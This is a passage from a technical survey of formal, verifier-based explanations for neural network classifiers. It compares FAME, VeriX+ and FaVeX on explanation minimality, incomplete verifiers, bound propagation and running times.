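Boumazouza and colleagues define the distance to minimality as the number of features in FAME's explanation that are missing from the closest minimal explanation. They give averages of 44.21 for the fully connected MNIST network and 104.09 for the convolutional one. In their table, however, these numbers are the sizes of the "candidate set", apparently the features still undecided after the attacks. Exact refinement removed far fewer features than that.

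| Network | Features before refinement | Candidate set | Features removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 225.1 | 44.2 | 0.7 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 122.1 | 104.1 | 8.6 |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 332.7 | 11.9 | 0.1 |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 322.4 | 219.6 | 0.0 |

The size of the candidate set is an upper limit on the distance, and it is known before the exact solver starts. On the convolutional GTSRB network, this limit was 220 features, but the solver then ran for about 130 seconds per image without removing any. On these small networks, CROWN had already freed nearly every feature that an exact solver could free from the same starting point.

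A small distance does not mean the explanation is close to the minimum size. On the fully connected GTSRB network, exact refinement removed only 0.1 features on average, but VeriX+ found explanations 19 features smaller.

### What "order-free" leaves out

FAME does not rank the features in advance, and the bounds that prove a batch also supply the scores for choosing it. It still uses an order in some steps, although Boumazouza and colleagues present it as the first formal explanation method that needs no traversal order. The greedy rule sorts the features by these scores in each round, the single-feature tests go through a list in a given order, and the exact refinement uses the VeriX+ order.

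FAME can also make the same mistakes as a fixed order. In the network with two ReLUs above, only m = 1 leaves any budget in the first round. Feature 1 has a cost of zero, so FAME frees it first. In the next round, each ReLU's input can reach 1 again and the budget returns to −0.5. The single tests fail too, so the result is {2, 3} instead of {1}. As with a fixed order, this happens because the costs with m = 1 measure the effect of each feature changing alone.

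## What happens to minimality when the verifier can answer unknown

When the verifier answers "unknown", the deletion algorithm keeps the feature fixed. The explanation is still sufficient, because the set of freed features has not changed and so the last successful proof still covers it. It may not be minimal, because the decision might also hold with that feature free.

### How much longer explanations become

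The number of extra features an incomplete verifier leaves in the explanation depends on the network and the radius. Replacing the complete verifier with DeepPoly lengthened Wu and colleagues' MNIST explanations by 83%, but their traffic-sign explanations by only 8%, from 357 to 385 pixels. They attribute the difference to the radius, which was 5% of the pixel range for MNIST and 0.5% for the signs. With a small radius, bound propagation can often answer a query without search. DeepPoly cut the average time for a digit from 175 to 106 seconds but saved no time on the traffic signs (858 seconds against 854).

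After its first "unknown", a run with the incomplete verifier has a different set of free features than the run with the complete verifier, and the two can end at quite different explanations. The 150 extra pixels on MNIST are therefore not a count of unnecessary pixels.

### Minimal for a given verifier

An explanation is verifier-minimal if the verifier in use proves it sufficient but can no longer do so when any one feature is removed. For a complete verifier, this is ordinary minimality. Boumazouza and colleagues call the version for propagated bounds an abstract minimal explanation and note that it is strictly weaker than ordinary minimality.

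Verifier-minimality depends on the verifier as well as the network. For the four-unit network from the section on propagated bounds, {1, 2, 3} is verifier-minimal for IBP, {2, 3} for CROWN and {2} for α-CROWN. Even two implementations of CROWN can give different results. When a unit's input range is symmetric around zero, *On the Paradox of Certified Training* sets the slope of the lower line to 0, while *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (2020) sets it to 1. If the margin is ReLU(z) − z + 0.5 and z ranges over [−1, 1], slope 1 gives a lower bound of 0.5 and slope 0 gives −0.5.

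When one verifier is called stronger than another, this usually means stronger on average. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* measured how many images each method could certify on an ordinarily trained MNIST network as the radius grew. The area under the curve was 0.73 for IBP, 2.15 for CROWN-IBP and 3.36 for CROWN. But the paper notes that there are only a few pairs of methods where one provably always gives tighter bounds than the other. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* likewise places CROWN-IBP between IBP and CROWN in practice but not on every query.

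IBP can even give a tighter bound than CROWN. Suppose the margin is ReLU(x₁) + 0.5 and x₁ ranges over [−0.9, 1]. CROWN uses slope 1 for the ReLU's lower bound, which gives −0.9 + 0.5 = −0.4. IBP gives 0.5 because a ReLU never outputs less than 0. Since IBP takes little compute, a program can run both methods and accept a proof from either.

### A counterexample for every kept feature

Propagated bounds cannot show that a feature is necessary, so proving that an explanation is minimal requires a counterexample for each kept feature, for instance from a gradient attack. The counterexample for a feature may change only that feature and the free ones.

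Counterexamples for only some of the kept features still limit how many can be unnecessary. If 80 of 100 kept features have a counterexample, any smaller explanation contained in this one must include all 80, so at most 20 features can be unnecessary. FAME's candidate set gives a limit of this kind, but it greatly overstated the gap on its four small networks.

### A weaker verifier can find a smaller explanation

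An "unknown" can also shorten an explanation. In the linear model from the first section, the margin is 0.5, and freeing features 1, 2 and 3 can lower it by up to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. Suppose the algorithm tests them in this order and a weaker verifier answers "unknown" for feature 1.

| Feature tested | Exact verifier | Verifier that fails on feature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1, free | unknown, stays fixed |
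| 2 | −0.1, stays fixed | 0.3, free |
| 3 | −0.1, stays fixed | 0.1, free |
| Explanation | {2, 3} | {1} |

The numbers are the lowest margins. CROWN is exact on a linear model, so in practice the failure would come from a time limit or from approximation error in a nonlinear network with the same true margins.

The weaker verifier leads to the minimum explanation because its failure has the same effect as a better testing order. Freeing feature 1 would use up most of the margin, so keeping it fixed leaves room to free the other two. This is luck, and the measurements with DeepPoly show that failures usually make explanations longer. But for a single input, the size of an explanation is not a reliable measure of the verifier's strength.

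The explanation {1} is minimal, although the run contains no evidence of this. When the algorithm tested feature 1, the margin could fall only to 0.1, so no counterexample existed. Once features 2 and 3 are free, the margin can fall to −0.3, and even a simple attack would find a counterexample. Retesting an undecided feature at the end can therefore show that it is necessary, even if the verifier's bounds have become looser by then.

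If a stronger verifier continues from the weaker one's explanation, it can shorten that explanation or leave it unchanged. If it starts from scratch, it may end with a longer explanation than the weaker verifier found, as the exact verifier does in this example.

### Why one pass may not be enough

One pass with a complete verifier gives a minimal explanation. One pass with CROWN may not even give a verifier-minimal one, because CROWN's bounds can improve when more features become free. Take the margin

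m = ReLU(t) − t + 0.5, where t = x₁ + x₂

Both features are 0 at the actual input. Feature 1 can range over [−1, 0.9] and feature 2 over [0, 0.2]. ReLU(t) is never less than t, so the margin never drops below 0.5 and a complete verifier frees both features. (A network can produce the term −t with a second unit that is always active, as −ReLU(t + 2) + 2.)

| Features free | IBP | CROWN | True lowest margin |
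|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose the algorithm uses CROWN and tests feature 1 first. The range of t is [−1, 0.9], which extends further below zero than above it, so CROWN picks slope 0. The lower bound is −t + 0.5, which is −0.4 at t = 0.9, so feature 1 stays fixed. Feature 2 then passes its test, and the first pass ends with the explanation {1}.

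With feature 2 free, a second test of feature 1 succeeds. The range of t is now [−1, 1.1], so CROWN picks slope 1 and t cancels. The bound is 0.5, so feature 1 can also be freed and the explanation shrinks to the empty set. A single pass would have been enough if feature 2 had been tested before feature 1.

IBP cannot behave this way, because its bounds never improve on a larger range. After one pass with IBP, the explanation {1} is verifier-minimal.

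CROWN behaves this way because it switches between two slopes. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) studies two variants of CROWN that always use the same slope, 0 in one and 1 in the other. In the example, slope 0 gives bounds of −0.4 for feature 1 alone and −0.6 for both features, while slope 1 gives 0.5 in both cases. Neither variant does better on the larger range than on the smaller one. α-CROWN can also avoid the problem, since its optimiser may move the slope away from 0. For feature 1 alone, the bound turns positive once the slope exceeds about 0.44. If the optimiser stops before that, α-CROWN fails as CROWN does.

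Enlarging the input range never makes the query itself easier to satisfy. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis et al., 2026) proves this for each combination of ReLU signs. If a query has no counterexample with a given combination, neither does any query on the same network with a smaller input range. The paper's version of Marabou stores these combinations and skips them in later queries.

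This makes some "unknown" answers useful. If a batch query runs out of time, the combinations it has already ruled out are also ruled out for queries about parts of the batch. Elsaleh and colleagues report speedups of up to 1.9 times across three tasks, including computing minimal explanations. Their technique does not carry over from one pass of the deletion algorithm to the next, because the ranges in the second pass are at least as large as those in the first.

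A verifier-minimal explanation therefore requires repeated passes. Boumazouza and colleagues repeat their single-feature tests until a full pass frees nothing. In that last pass, the verifier fails to prove that any remaining feature can be added to the final freed set, which is what verifier-minimality requires. Later passes can skip features that already have a counterexample, since these would fail again. Wu and colleagues made only one pass with DeepPoly, so some of their 331-pixel explanations may not have been verifier-minimal.

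Repeated passes still test features one at a time. In an example from the previous section, CROWN cannot prove that either of two features may vary alone, but it can prove that both may vary together. The set {1, 2} is then verifier-minimal even though CROWN can prove that the empty set is sufficient, which cannot happen with a complete verifier.

Boumazouza and colleagues state a stronger result for FAME: no larger set passes if every batch search finds the largest possible batch. But FAME tests features one at a time after its last batch search. If a test frees a feature, CROWN's bounds change and another batch might pass. Their proof does not cover this case, and the algorithm does not search for batches again.

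### Leaving undecided features free

De Palma and colleagues found no counterexamples on their two convolutional networks with the ordinary deletion procedure. To address this, they propose verifier-optimal robust explanations, which their system FaVeX computes. These divide the features into a set R of features proved free, a set C of features with a counterexample, and a set U of features for which the verifier answers unknown. The explanation consists of C and U together.

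1. Ask the verifier whether the decision holds when this feature varies together with everything in R and U.
2. If the verifier finds a proof, add the feature to R.
3. If it finds a counterexample, add the feature to C and keep it fixed from then on.
4. If the answer is "unknown", add the feature to U and leave it free in later queries.

The ordinary procedure differs only in the last step, where it fixes the feature, but this greatly affects the search for counterexamples. Once the verifier starts returning unknown, the range freed by the ordinary procedure almost stops growing, even if the true margin is still well above zero. Each later query adds only one feature to this range, which may never be enough to change the decision. If the features with unknown results stay free, the range keeps growing until an attack succeeds.

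Fixing C and U is sufficient because the last successful proof covered every feature in R. That proof also covered any unknowns that were free at the time, so FaVeX could move those to R as well, but the printed algorithm leaves them in U. This should seldom matter, since a verifier that has failed on one range will rarely succeed on a larger one.

De Palma and colleagues compared the two procedures on these networks, using the same testing order, verifier and time limit for both. The averages again cover ten images for the smaller network and three for the larger one.

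| Network | Dataset, radius | Ordinary: features kept | Ordinary: time | New: features kept | With counterexample | Unknown | New: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 ReLUs | MNIST, 0.25 | 248 | 2,690 s | 255 | 160 | 94 | 613 s |
| 25,000 ReLUs | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 461 | 8,984 s | 462 | 210 | 252 | 1,151 s |
| 230,000 ReLUs | MNIST, 0.25 | 452 | 14,318 s | 457 | 207 | 249 | 4,447 s |
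| 230,000 ReLUs | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 731 | 25,487 s | 733 | 467 | 266 | 6,533 s |

For the larger network on MNIST, the new procedure found 207 counterexamples per image instead of none, took less than a third of the time and kept only 1% more features. In the other settings, it was four to eight times as fast and kept at most 3% more features.

The new procedure saves time because the verifier usually finds a counterexample quickly but returns "unknown" only after a long search. But the time limit cannot explain every "unknown". On the larger network, the ordinary procedure left 452 pixels of each digit undecided in 14,318 seconds. Even if it spent all that time on those pixels, it averaged only 32 seconds on each, about half the 60-second limit. Many of those queries must have ended early, for reasons De Palma and colleagues do not explain, so a longer limit would not necessarily settle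 them.

The similar sizes suggest that the ordinary procedure also frees very few features after its first "unknown". Of the 784 pixels in a digit, the new procedure proved about 327 free on the larger network. It then let another 249 vary without a proof, and found a counterexample for each of the other 207. The 249 unknown pixels are a rough measure of the gap between what the verifier can prove and what an attack can refute.

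### A problem with the definition

De Palma and colleagues define a verifier-optimal explanation by three conditions.

1. The verifier proves the decision with R free, but not with R and any one feature from C or U free.
2. The verifier reaches no answer with R and U free.
3. For each feature in C, the verifier finds a counterexample with R, U and that feature free.

The second condition needs an exception when U is empty, because the first condition then requires a proof for the same range. The first condition has a more serious problem, which appears in the paper's example of the small nine-feature breast-cancer classifier, with a radius of 0.6 and features tested in order from 1 to 9.

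| Feature | Unknowns stay fixed | Unknowns stay free |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | free | free |
| 6 | counterexample | counterexample |
| 7 | unknown | unknown |
| 8 | free | counterexample |
| 9 | unknown | counterexample |
| Explanation | {6, 7, 9} | {6, 7, 8, 9} |

In the right-hand column, R contains features 1 to 5, and feature 8 is in C. Under the first condition, the verifier should therefore be unable to prove the decision with features 1 to 5 and 8 free. But it proved this after two splits in the run with unknowns fixed, so the explanation {6, 7, 8, 9} seems to violate the definition it is supposed to illustrate.

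The linear model has the same problem. Suppose the verifier again fails on feature 1, which now goes into U and stays free. Freeing feature 2 as well lowers the margin to −0.1, so feature 2 goes into C. The same happens with feature 3. The explanation is {1, 2, 3} and R is empty, although the verifier can prove that feature 2 alone may vary, with a lowest margin of 0.3.

De Palma and colleagues state as a theorem that FaVeX always meets the definition, but in the proof they say only that the three conditions hold by construction. After the first "unknown", FaVeX includes the unknowns in its queries, so it never checks the first condition for the features that follow. One repair is to test the features in C and U again at the end with only R free. In the nine-feature example, this would free feature 8 and give {6, 7, 9}. The extra queries would take time, and the small differences in size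 suggest that they would free few features on the convolutional networks. A simpler repair is to drop the claim that R cannot grow. Neither repair affects the guarantee that fixing C and U preserves the decision.

The paper mentions a digit for which the new explanation leaves four more pixels free than the ordinary one, and presents it as another example of what happens to feature 8. But feature 8 is no longer free in the new explanation, so "more" should probably be "fewer".

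### What a user can conclude from a kept feature

A feature in C is not always necessary, but feature 6 in the nine-feature example is, because its counterexample changes only feature 6 and features proved free. It must stay in the explanation {6, 7, 8, 9} and in any smaller explanation within it. An explanation that includes a feature outside this set might not need feature 6.

The counterexample for feature 8 came after feature 7 had joined the unknowns, and it depends on changing feature 7 too. It shows that an explanation contained in {6, 7, 8, 9} must fix feature 7 or feature 8, but not which one. A program can check whether a counterexample depends on changing unknown features by setting them back to their actual values and running the network again. If the decision is still different from the original, the tested feature is necessary. If not, the feature may still be necessary, because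 there might be another counterexample that doesn't change the unknown features.

If a stronger verifier could prove the decision with R and U free, C would be a truly minimal explanation, because each of its features already has the counterexample that minimality requires. In the linear model, C = {2, 3} is minimal because freeing feature 1 alone leaves a margin of at least 0.1. For the digits on the 230,000-ReLU network, one successful query per image would shorten the explanation from about 457 pixels to 207. It may therefore be worth giving this query much more time than the others, although the verifier may find a counterexample instead.

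An unknown feature may be essential or superfluous. De Palma and colleagues describe unknowns as less important to the decision than features with counterexamples, and for one digit they show that the pixels with counterexamples trace a plausible change into another digit. But this ranking can fail, as in the linear model, where the only unknown is feature 1, which affects the margin most.

The division between pixels with a counterexample and unknowns also depends on settings unrelated to the network's decision. When De Palma and colleagues raised the number of search-tree leaves that FaVeX may store from 25 to 500, the average number of pixels with a counterexample for the larger MNIST network fell from 207 to 186 and the number of unknowns rose from 249 to 270, so the total hardly changed.

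A high share of counterexamples does not mean that an explanation is good. For the larger CIFAR-10 network, the VeriX order gave counterexamples for 77% of the kept features and the α-CROWN order for 64%, but the VeriX explanations were longer, with 945 features instead of 733. A poor order soon reaches a point where nearly every remaining feature has a counterexample, meaning that letting the feature vary can change the network's decision.

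These distinctions matter when explanations are used to audit a model. Wu and colleagues suggest that if a network that diagnoses skin diseases is biased, the presence of skin tone in its explanations could reveal it. With an incomplete verifier, skin tone may be there only because a query ran out of time. An auditor would need a counterexample in which the diagnosis changes with skin tone, and should check which other features change in it. If the explanation leaves out skin tone, the proof is valid even with an incomplete verifier. As long as the features in the explanation keep their values, no change of skin tone within the radius can alter the diagnosis. But that proof covers one patient and one explanation, and another minimal explanation for the same patient may include skin tone.

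## Network sizes and running times reached so far

FaVeX has explained decisions of networks with up to 230,000 ReLUs and 17.2 million parameters, more than any other system described so far. None of its explanations for the largest networks is known to be minimal. Most experiments in which an exact solver settles every query have used networks with a few tens of ReLUs.

The number of ReLUs has barely grown since 2019. The digit networks of Ignatiev and colleagues had one hidden layer of 15 or 20 units, as Wu and colleagues point out, and VeriX+'s image networks have 20 ReLUs each. Even the convolutional networks are shallower than their name suggests, because the layer tables published by Wu, Li and colleagues list no activation function after the convolutions, so the inputs to the 20 ReLUs are linear functions of the image. The tasks have advanced more, from two classes to ten and from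 digits alone to colour photographs as well, though restricting perturbations to a radius also makes the queries easier. Gomes and colleagues, who set no radius, reached 48 ReLUs at about two minutes per digit.

The table below lists the main results. The VeriX+ rows report results with its own traversal order and binary search, and the FAME rows report results with the greedy rule and no exact refinement. FaVeX's verifier is OVAL, a branch-and-bound framework that computes bounds with the algorithm behind α,β-CROWN.

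| Method, verifier | Network | Dataset, radius | Inputs explained | Time per input | Share of input kept | Minimality proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX+, Marabou | fully connected, 20 ReLUs, 8,000 parameters | MNIST, 0.05 | up to 100 | 28 s | 23% | yes |
| VeriX+, Marabou | convolutional, 20 ReLUs, 4,000 parameters | GTSRB, 0.01 | up to 100 | 251 s | 35% | yes |
| VeriX+, Marabou | convolutional, 20 ReLUs, 4,000 parameters | CIFAR-10, 0.01 | up to 100 | 371 s | 54% | yes |
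| VeriX+, Marabou | transformer, size not given | TaxiNet, 0.01 | up to 100 | 378 s | 91 pixels | unclear |
| VeriX+, Marabou | transformer, size not given | IMDB, 0.05 | not given | 37 s | under 3% | unclear |
| FAME, CROWN | convolutional, 20 ReLUs, 4,000 parameters | GTSRB, 0.01 | up to 100 | 7 s | 31% | no |
| FAME, CROWN | ResNet-2B, roughly 4,000 to 6,000 ReLUs, over 100,000 parameters | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 100 | about 32 min | 76% | no |
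| FaVeX, OVAL | fully connected, 20 ReLUs, 31,000 parameters | MNIST, 0.1 | 100 | 21 s | 9% | yes |
| FaVeX, OVAL | fully connected, 100 ReLUs, 157,000 parameters | MNIST, 0.2 | 100 | 48 s | 11% | yes |
| FaVeX, OVAL | fully connected, 100 ReLUs, 157,000 parameters | GTSRB, 0.1 | 100 | 30 s | 28% | yes |
| FaVeX, OVAL | fully connected, 100 ReLUs, 157,000 parameters | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 100 | 14 s | 20% | yes |
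| FaVeX, OVAL | convolutional, 24,600 ReLUs, 218,000 parameters | MNIST, 0.25 | 10 | 613 s | 32% | no |
| FaVeX, OVAL | convolutional, 24,600 ReLUs, 218,000 parameters | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 10 | 1,151 s | 45% | no |
| FaVeX, OVAL | convolutional, 230,000 ReLUs, 17.2 million parameters | MNIST, 0.25 | 3 | 4,447 s | 58% | no |
| FaVeX, OVAL | convolutional, 230,000 ReLUs, 17.2 million parameters | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 3 | 6,533 s | 72% | no |

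De Palma and colleagues give their network sizes for 32 × 32 colour images, so the versions for digits are smaller. The smallest network has about 8,000 parameters on MNIST.

Each "yes" in the last column assumes that no query ran out of time, which may not always be true for FaVeX. If every query had been answered exactly, all of its search methods would have returned identical explanations. But on GTSRB with 100 ReLUs, their average explanation sizes range from 286.99 to 287.02 features, a total difference of three features over 100 images, so a few queries probably ended without an answer.

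### Why the number of ReLUs is a poor guide

On MNIST, FaVeX's average time rises from 21 seconds on the smallest network to 4,447 seconds on the largest, a factor of about 200, while the number of ReLUs grows by a factor of roughly 10,000. The times on the two convolutional networks understate the difficulty because each query stops after 60 seconds, with or without an answer. Testing all 784 pixels one by one can therefore take at most about 13 hours, but some queries might run far longer without the limit. On the small networks, the number of ReLUs doesn't predict the time. FaVeX takes 14 seconds per image on a CIFAR-10 network with 100 ReLUs and 21 seconds per image on an MNIST network with 20.

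The number of unstable ReLUs determines how hard a query is, and it depends on the radius and on how the network was trained. VeriX+'s fully connected digit network and FaVeX's smallest one have the same layers. On average, VeriX+ keeps 23% of the pixels at a radius of 0.05, while FaVeX keeps only 9% at a radius of 0.1. A larger radius normally makes explanations longer, so the radius doesn't explain the difference. De Palma and colleagues trained the FaVeX network with a penalty on large weights, which may have made it less sensitive. The averages also cover different images, because VeriX+ leaves out images whose decision no change within the radius can alter.

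Wu, Li and colleagues measured the effect of training directly by retraining their fully connected digit network on a mixture of ordinary images and images altered by an attack. Among correctly classified test images, the share whose decision was stable at a radius of 0.05 rose from 4% to 52%. The explanations for the remaining images shrank from 177 to 128 pixels on average, although the network still had 20 ReLUs.

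FaVeX's convolutional networks received a stronger form of such training, which optimises them so that a verifier can prove their decisions stable. The training radius was 0.2 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10. The explanations use larger radii, up to eight times as large on CIFAR-10, and many explanations would probably be empty at the training radius. As with the IBP results described earlier, success on these networks is weak evidence of success on ordinarily trained ones. De Palma and colleagues describe their networks as small compared with those in many real applications.

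The figures also depend on what counts as a feature. A 32 × 32 colour image needs 1,024 tests if each pixel is one feature, with each test freeing three values at once, and 3,072 tests if each colour value is a feature. FAME's test on ResNet-2B uses whole pixels. De Palma and colleagues also refer to the features of CIFAR-10 images as pixels, and none of their average explanation sizes exceeds 1,024. The shares in the table therefore assume one feature per pixel. If each colour value were a feature, FaVeX's shares on GTSRB and CIFAR-10 would be a third as large.

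The hardware also differs. FAME's main experiments ran on an Apple computer, its ResNet-2B experiment on an Nvidia A100 GPU, and FaVeX on an older Nvidia GPU. Running times can't be simply converted from one machine to another. When Boumazouza and colleagues reran VeriX+ on its own networks, it took 14 seconds instead of the originally reported 28 on the fully connected digit network, but 57 seconds instead of 42 on the convolutional one.

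The averages for the largest network come from three images per dataset, and explanation sizes vary a lot between images. When Bassan and colleagues stopped their CIFAR-10 runs after 1,000 seconds, the explanations averaged 308 pixels, with a standard deviation of 237. If sizes varied as much on FaVeX's largest network, the standard error of a three-image average would be about 137 pixels, or 13% of the image. The 72% in the last row could then easily be 60% or 85% on a larger sample.

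### FAME on a residual network

ResNet-2B is a CIFAR-10 classifier from the VNN-COMP benchmarks with five convolutional and two linear layers. It contains two residual blocks, each of which adds its input to the output of its layers. Boumazouza and colleagues do not give the number of ReLUs, but the layer shapes they list imply about 4,200 if each block has one layer of ReLUs and about 6,200 if it has two, as is usual. Either way, ResNet-2B has a few hundred times as many ReLUs as FAME's other test networks, but fewer than either of FaVeX's convolutional networks.

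The explanations used the same radius as the network's adversarial training, 2/255. VeriX+ with Marabou consistently ran out of time or memory. FAME finished on all the images it processed, and the paper reports averages over 100 images for three configurations.

- **One round** freed 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels in 51 seconds. CROWN's bounds were too loose to justify a larger batch.
- **Repeated rounds** freed 476 pixels, or 46% of the image, in 1,935 seconds (about 32 minutes).
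- **The full pipeline**, which adds tests of single pixels, freed 241 pixels. The paper gives no separate time for it.

The last figure is puzzling because testing more pixels can only add to the freed set, so the full pipeline should free at least 476. The paper does not explain the drop. According to the paper, the full pipeline includes "final safety checks", which may have rejected some of the earlier batches. That would fit the printed algorithm, which can free too many features because, as described earlier, it does not track how much of the budget previous batches have used. If so, the 476 pixels were never all proved free. The two averages may also come from different images, since the paper describes only the lower one as covering the full dataset.

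Another possibility is that the paper mislabels pixels kept as pixels freed. An explanation that shrank from 476 to 241 pixels would make sense, and the paper calls the 476 a "size" at one point. But it explicitly describes both numbers as freed pixels, and the 5.5 pixels from a single round would then be an implausibly short explanation.

According to the printed figures, the final explanation keeps 783 of 1,024 pixels (76%). Boumazouza and colleagues attribute this to CROWN's loose bounds on deep networks and expect α-CROWN to improve the result. They do not report how many of the 783 pixels have a counterexample, so most of them could be unnecessary. The method ran on a network with residual connections where the exact method failed, but the experiment does not yet show that the resulting explanations are short enough to be informative.

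### Transformers, text and industrial data

VeriX+ explains two transformers that perform quite different tasks. The TaxiNet transformer outputs a distance rather than a class, so an explanation guarantees that the output stays within a chosen tolerance δ of its original value. The size of the explanation depends on both δ and the radius. Wu, Li and colleagues show explanations for both this transformer and a fully connected network on only one image, where the transformer's explanation is more compact.

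The other transformer classifies IMDB film reviews. In the phrase "one of the more intelligent children's movies to hit theaters this year", fixing the words "intelligent" and "movies" would be enough if no change to the other words' vectors within the radius could flip the classification. The measured explanations average 15 words or word pieces. The reviews all had more than 500, so this is less than 3% of the text, by far the smallest share in the table. The paper does not report how many reviews with longer explanations the average leaves out. The guarantee covers only small shifts in the word vectors, and replacing a word may move its vector much further.

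The size of these transformers is unclear because the conference paper leaves the structure of all its models to an appendix of its extended version. Marabou is the only verifier named in the paper for the queries, so it presumably answered those about the transformers too. Transformers normally multiply together values computed from the input and apply the softmax function. Neither operation is piecewise linear, so exact answers are harder to guarantee than for ReLU networks, and some of the explanations may therefore not be minimal. Wu, Li and colleagues state that their method does not yet scale to today's large models, including large language models.

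In slides from June 2025 titled *Leveraging Verification to Enhance Formal Explainable AI for Neural Networks*, Boumazouza, Ducoffe and colleagues (2025) present preliminary results for an industrial network from Airbus that predicts 81 stress values in an aircraft structure from 216 load values. They compared an exact solver alone with a method that runs attacks, bound propagation and the exact solver in sequence. They then added a first step that uses one set of bounds to free a batch of features, as FAME does.

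Computing an explanation took 18 minutes and 48 seconds with the exact solver alone and 2.14 seconds with all the steps. The explanation contained 107 features in the first case and 36 in the second. The first bound calculation freed 176 of the 216 features on average, attacks settled most of the rest, and only four queries reached the exact solver.

The same method helped much less on MNIST, where the time fell from 3,877 to 496 seconds and the explanation stayed at about 111 pixels. The first calculation freed 286 of the 784 pixels, and 134 queries still needed the exact solver. The number of these queries explains much of the difference between the two cases.

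The size reduction on the industrial network is less certain than the speedup. The slides report 72 features without the batch step and 107 with it, but an exact solver that tests features in the same order should return the same number with or without the faster checks. On MNIST the two sizes agree, at 111.85. For the industrial run without the batch step, the slides also list 104 features for the attacks. If each of those attacks succeeded, the explanation must contain at least 104 features, so the 72 looks like an error. The slides give neither the size of the network nor the radius, so the result is hard to compare with the others.

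The examples on tabular data are smaller still. The breast-cancer example by De Palma and colleagues has only nine features. They expect FaVeX to behave similarly on data other than images because nothing in the algorithm is specific to images, except that text might require substantial changes to the verification methods because words are discrete.

### How useful a large explanation is

An explanation that keeps 58% of a handwritten digit or 76% of a photograph gives a person little idea of what mattered. De Palma and colleagues concede that the standard explanation of their largest network's prediction for one digit is too coarse to be meaningful.

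Short explanations are easy to compute without a proof, but they are seldom sufficient. Bassan and colleagues checked the explanations that Anchors gave for 100 images per dataset, using the small radii from their own experiments. Only 25% were sufficient on MNIST, 17% on GTSRB and 3% on CIFAR-10. Anchors took about half a second per MNIST image, compared with two minutes for their own method, whose explanations are all sufficient. Formal explanations are therefore large partly because they must be provably sufficient. Loose bounds and poor testing orders also add to their size, and better methods can reduce that part.

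De Palma and colleagues suggest looking separately at the features with a counterexample, which cover only a small part of their example digit. On average, these pixels make up 20% of a digit for the network with 24,600 ReLUs and 26% for the one with 230,000. For CIFAR-10 photographs, the averages are 21% and, on the largest network, 46%. This selection lacks the guarantee of the full explanation.

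Wu, Li and colleagues defend large explanations differently, arguing that the size itself is informative. On their ordinarily trained fully connected digit network, explanations averaged 177 pixels for correct decisions and 399 for wrong ones. For images altered by an attack, they averaged 466 and 562 pixels. In the earlier version of the paper, Wu, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise wrong decisions from the explanation's size and the network's confidence. Its accuracy was 82% on MNIST and 73% on GTSRB, on test images drawn from equal numbers of right and wrong decisions. Because the classifier used both signals, these accuracies do not show how much the size added.

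They also tested whether explanation size could be used to detect unfamiliar inputs. They gave the convolutional digit network 300 digits, 300 CIFAR-10 photographs and 300 traffic signs, with the colour images cropped and converted to grey. The unfamiliar images generally had larger explanations. The area under the ROC curve was 93% for the photographs and 98% for the traffic signs, meaning a randomly chosen traffic sign had a larger explanation than a randomly chosen digit about 98% of the time. The network's confidence, a standard measure for this purpose, did worse on both.

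This is good evidence that explanation size is informative, but the test was easy because a grey photograph looks nothing like a digit. Wu, Li and colleagues say they wanted to illustrate a use for explanations and did not try to beat the best detection methods. Explaining one image took 42 seconds on average for this network, while confidence comes with the prediction and needs no extra computation. A large explanation mainly indicates that small changes to many pixels can alter the decision, and a single lower bound on the margin might show much the same thing in a fraction of a second. Wu, Li and colleagues compare size only with confidence, not with such a bound.

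The evidence also comes from networks with 20 ReLUs, where an exact solver answers the queries. On FaVeX's largest digit network, the verifier reached no answer for more than half of the pixels in the average explanation. The explanation's size therefore reflects the verifier's limits as well as the network's behaviour, and only a test could show whether the signal is also present there.

An explanation can be easier to use when it addresses one specific mistake. In *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026) argue that some mistakes matter far more than others. For example, reading a stop sign as a 60 km/h limit is more dangerous than reading it as "no passing", even if the second mistake takes a smaller change to the image. The user of their system, ViTaX, names the dangerous class. ViTaX ranks the features by how strongly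 they push the decision towards that class, then uses binary search to find how many of the top-ranked features can vary together while a verifier still proves that the dangerous class scores lower than the predicted one. This takes about ten queries for a 784-pixel image of a digit.

The result is a set of freed features, the opposite of a usual explanation, so a larger set means a stronger guarantee. Its size cannot be compared with that of a VeriX explanation, although Wang and colleagues present small sets as an advantage. Their formal definition guarantees only that the network will not choose the named class, although they describe it as guaranteeing that the original classification persists. The network could still choose a third class. This weaker guarantee may be enough for a user who worries about one particular mistake.
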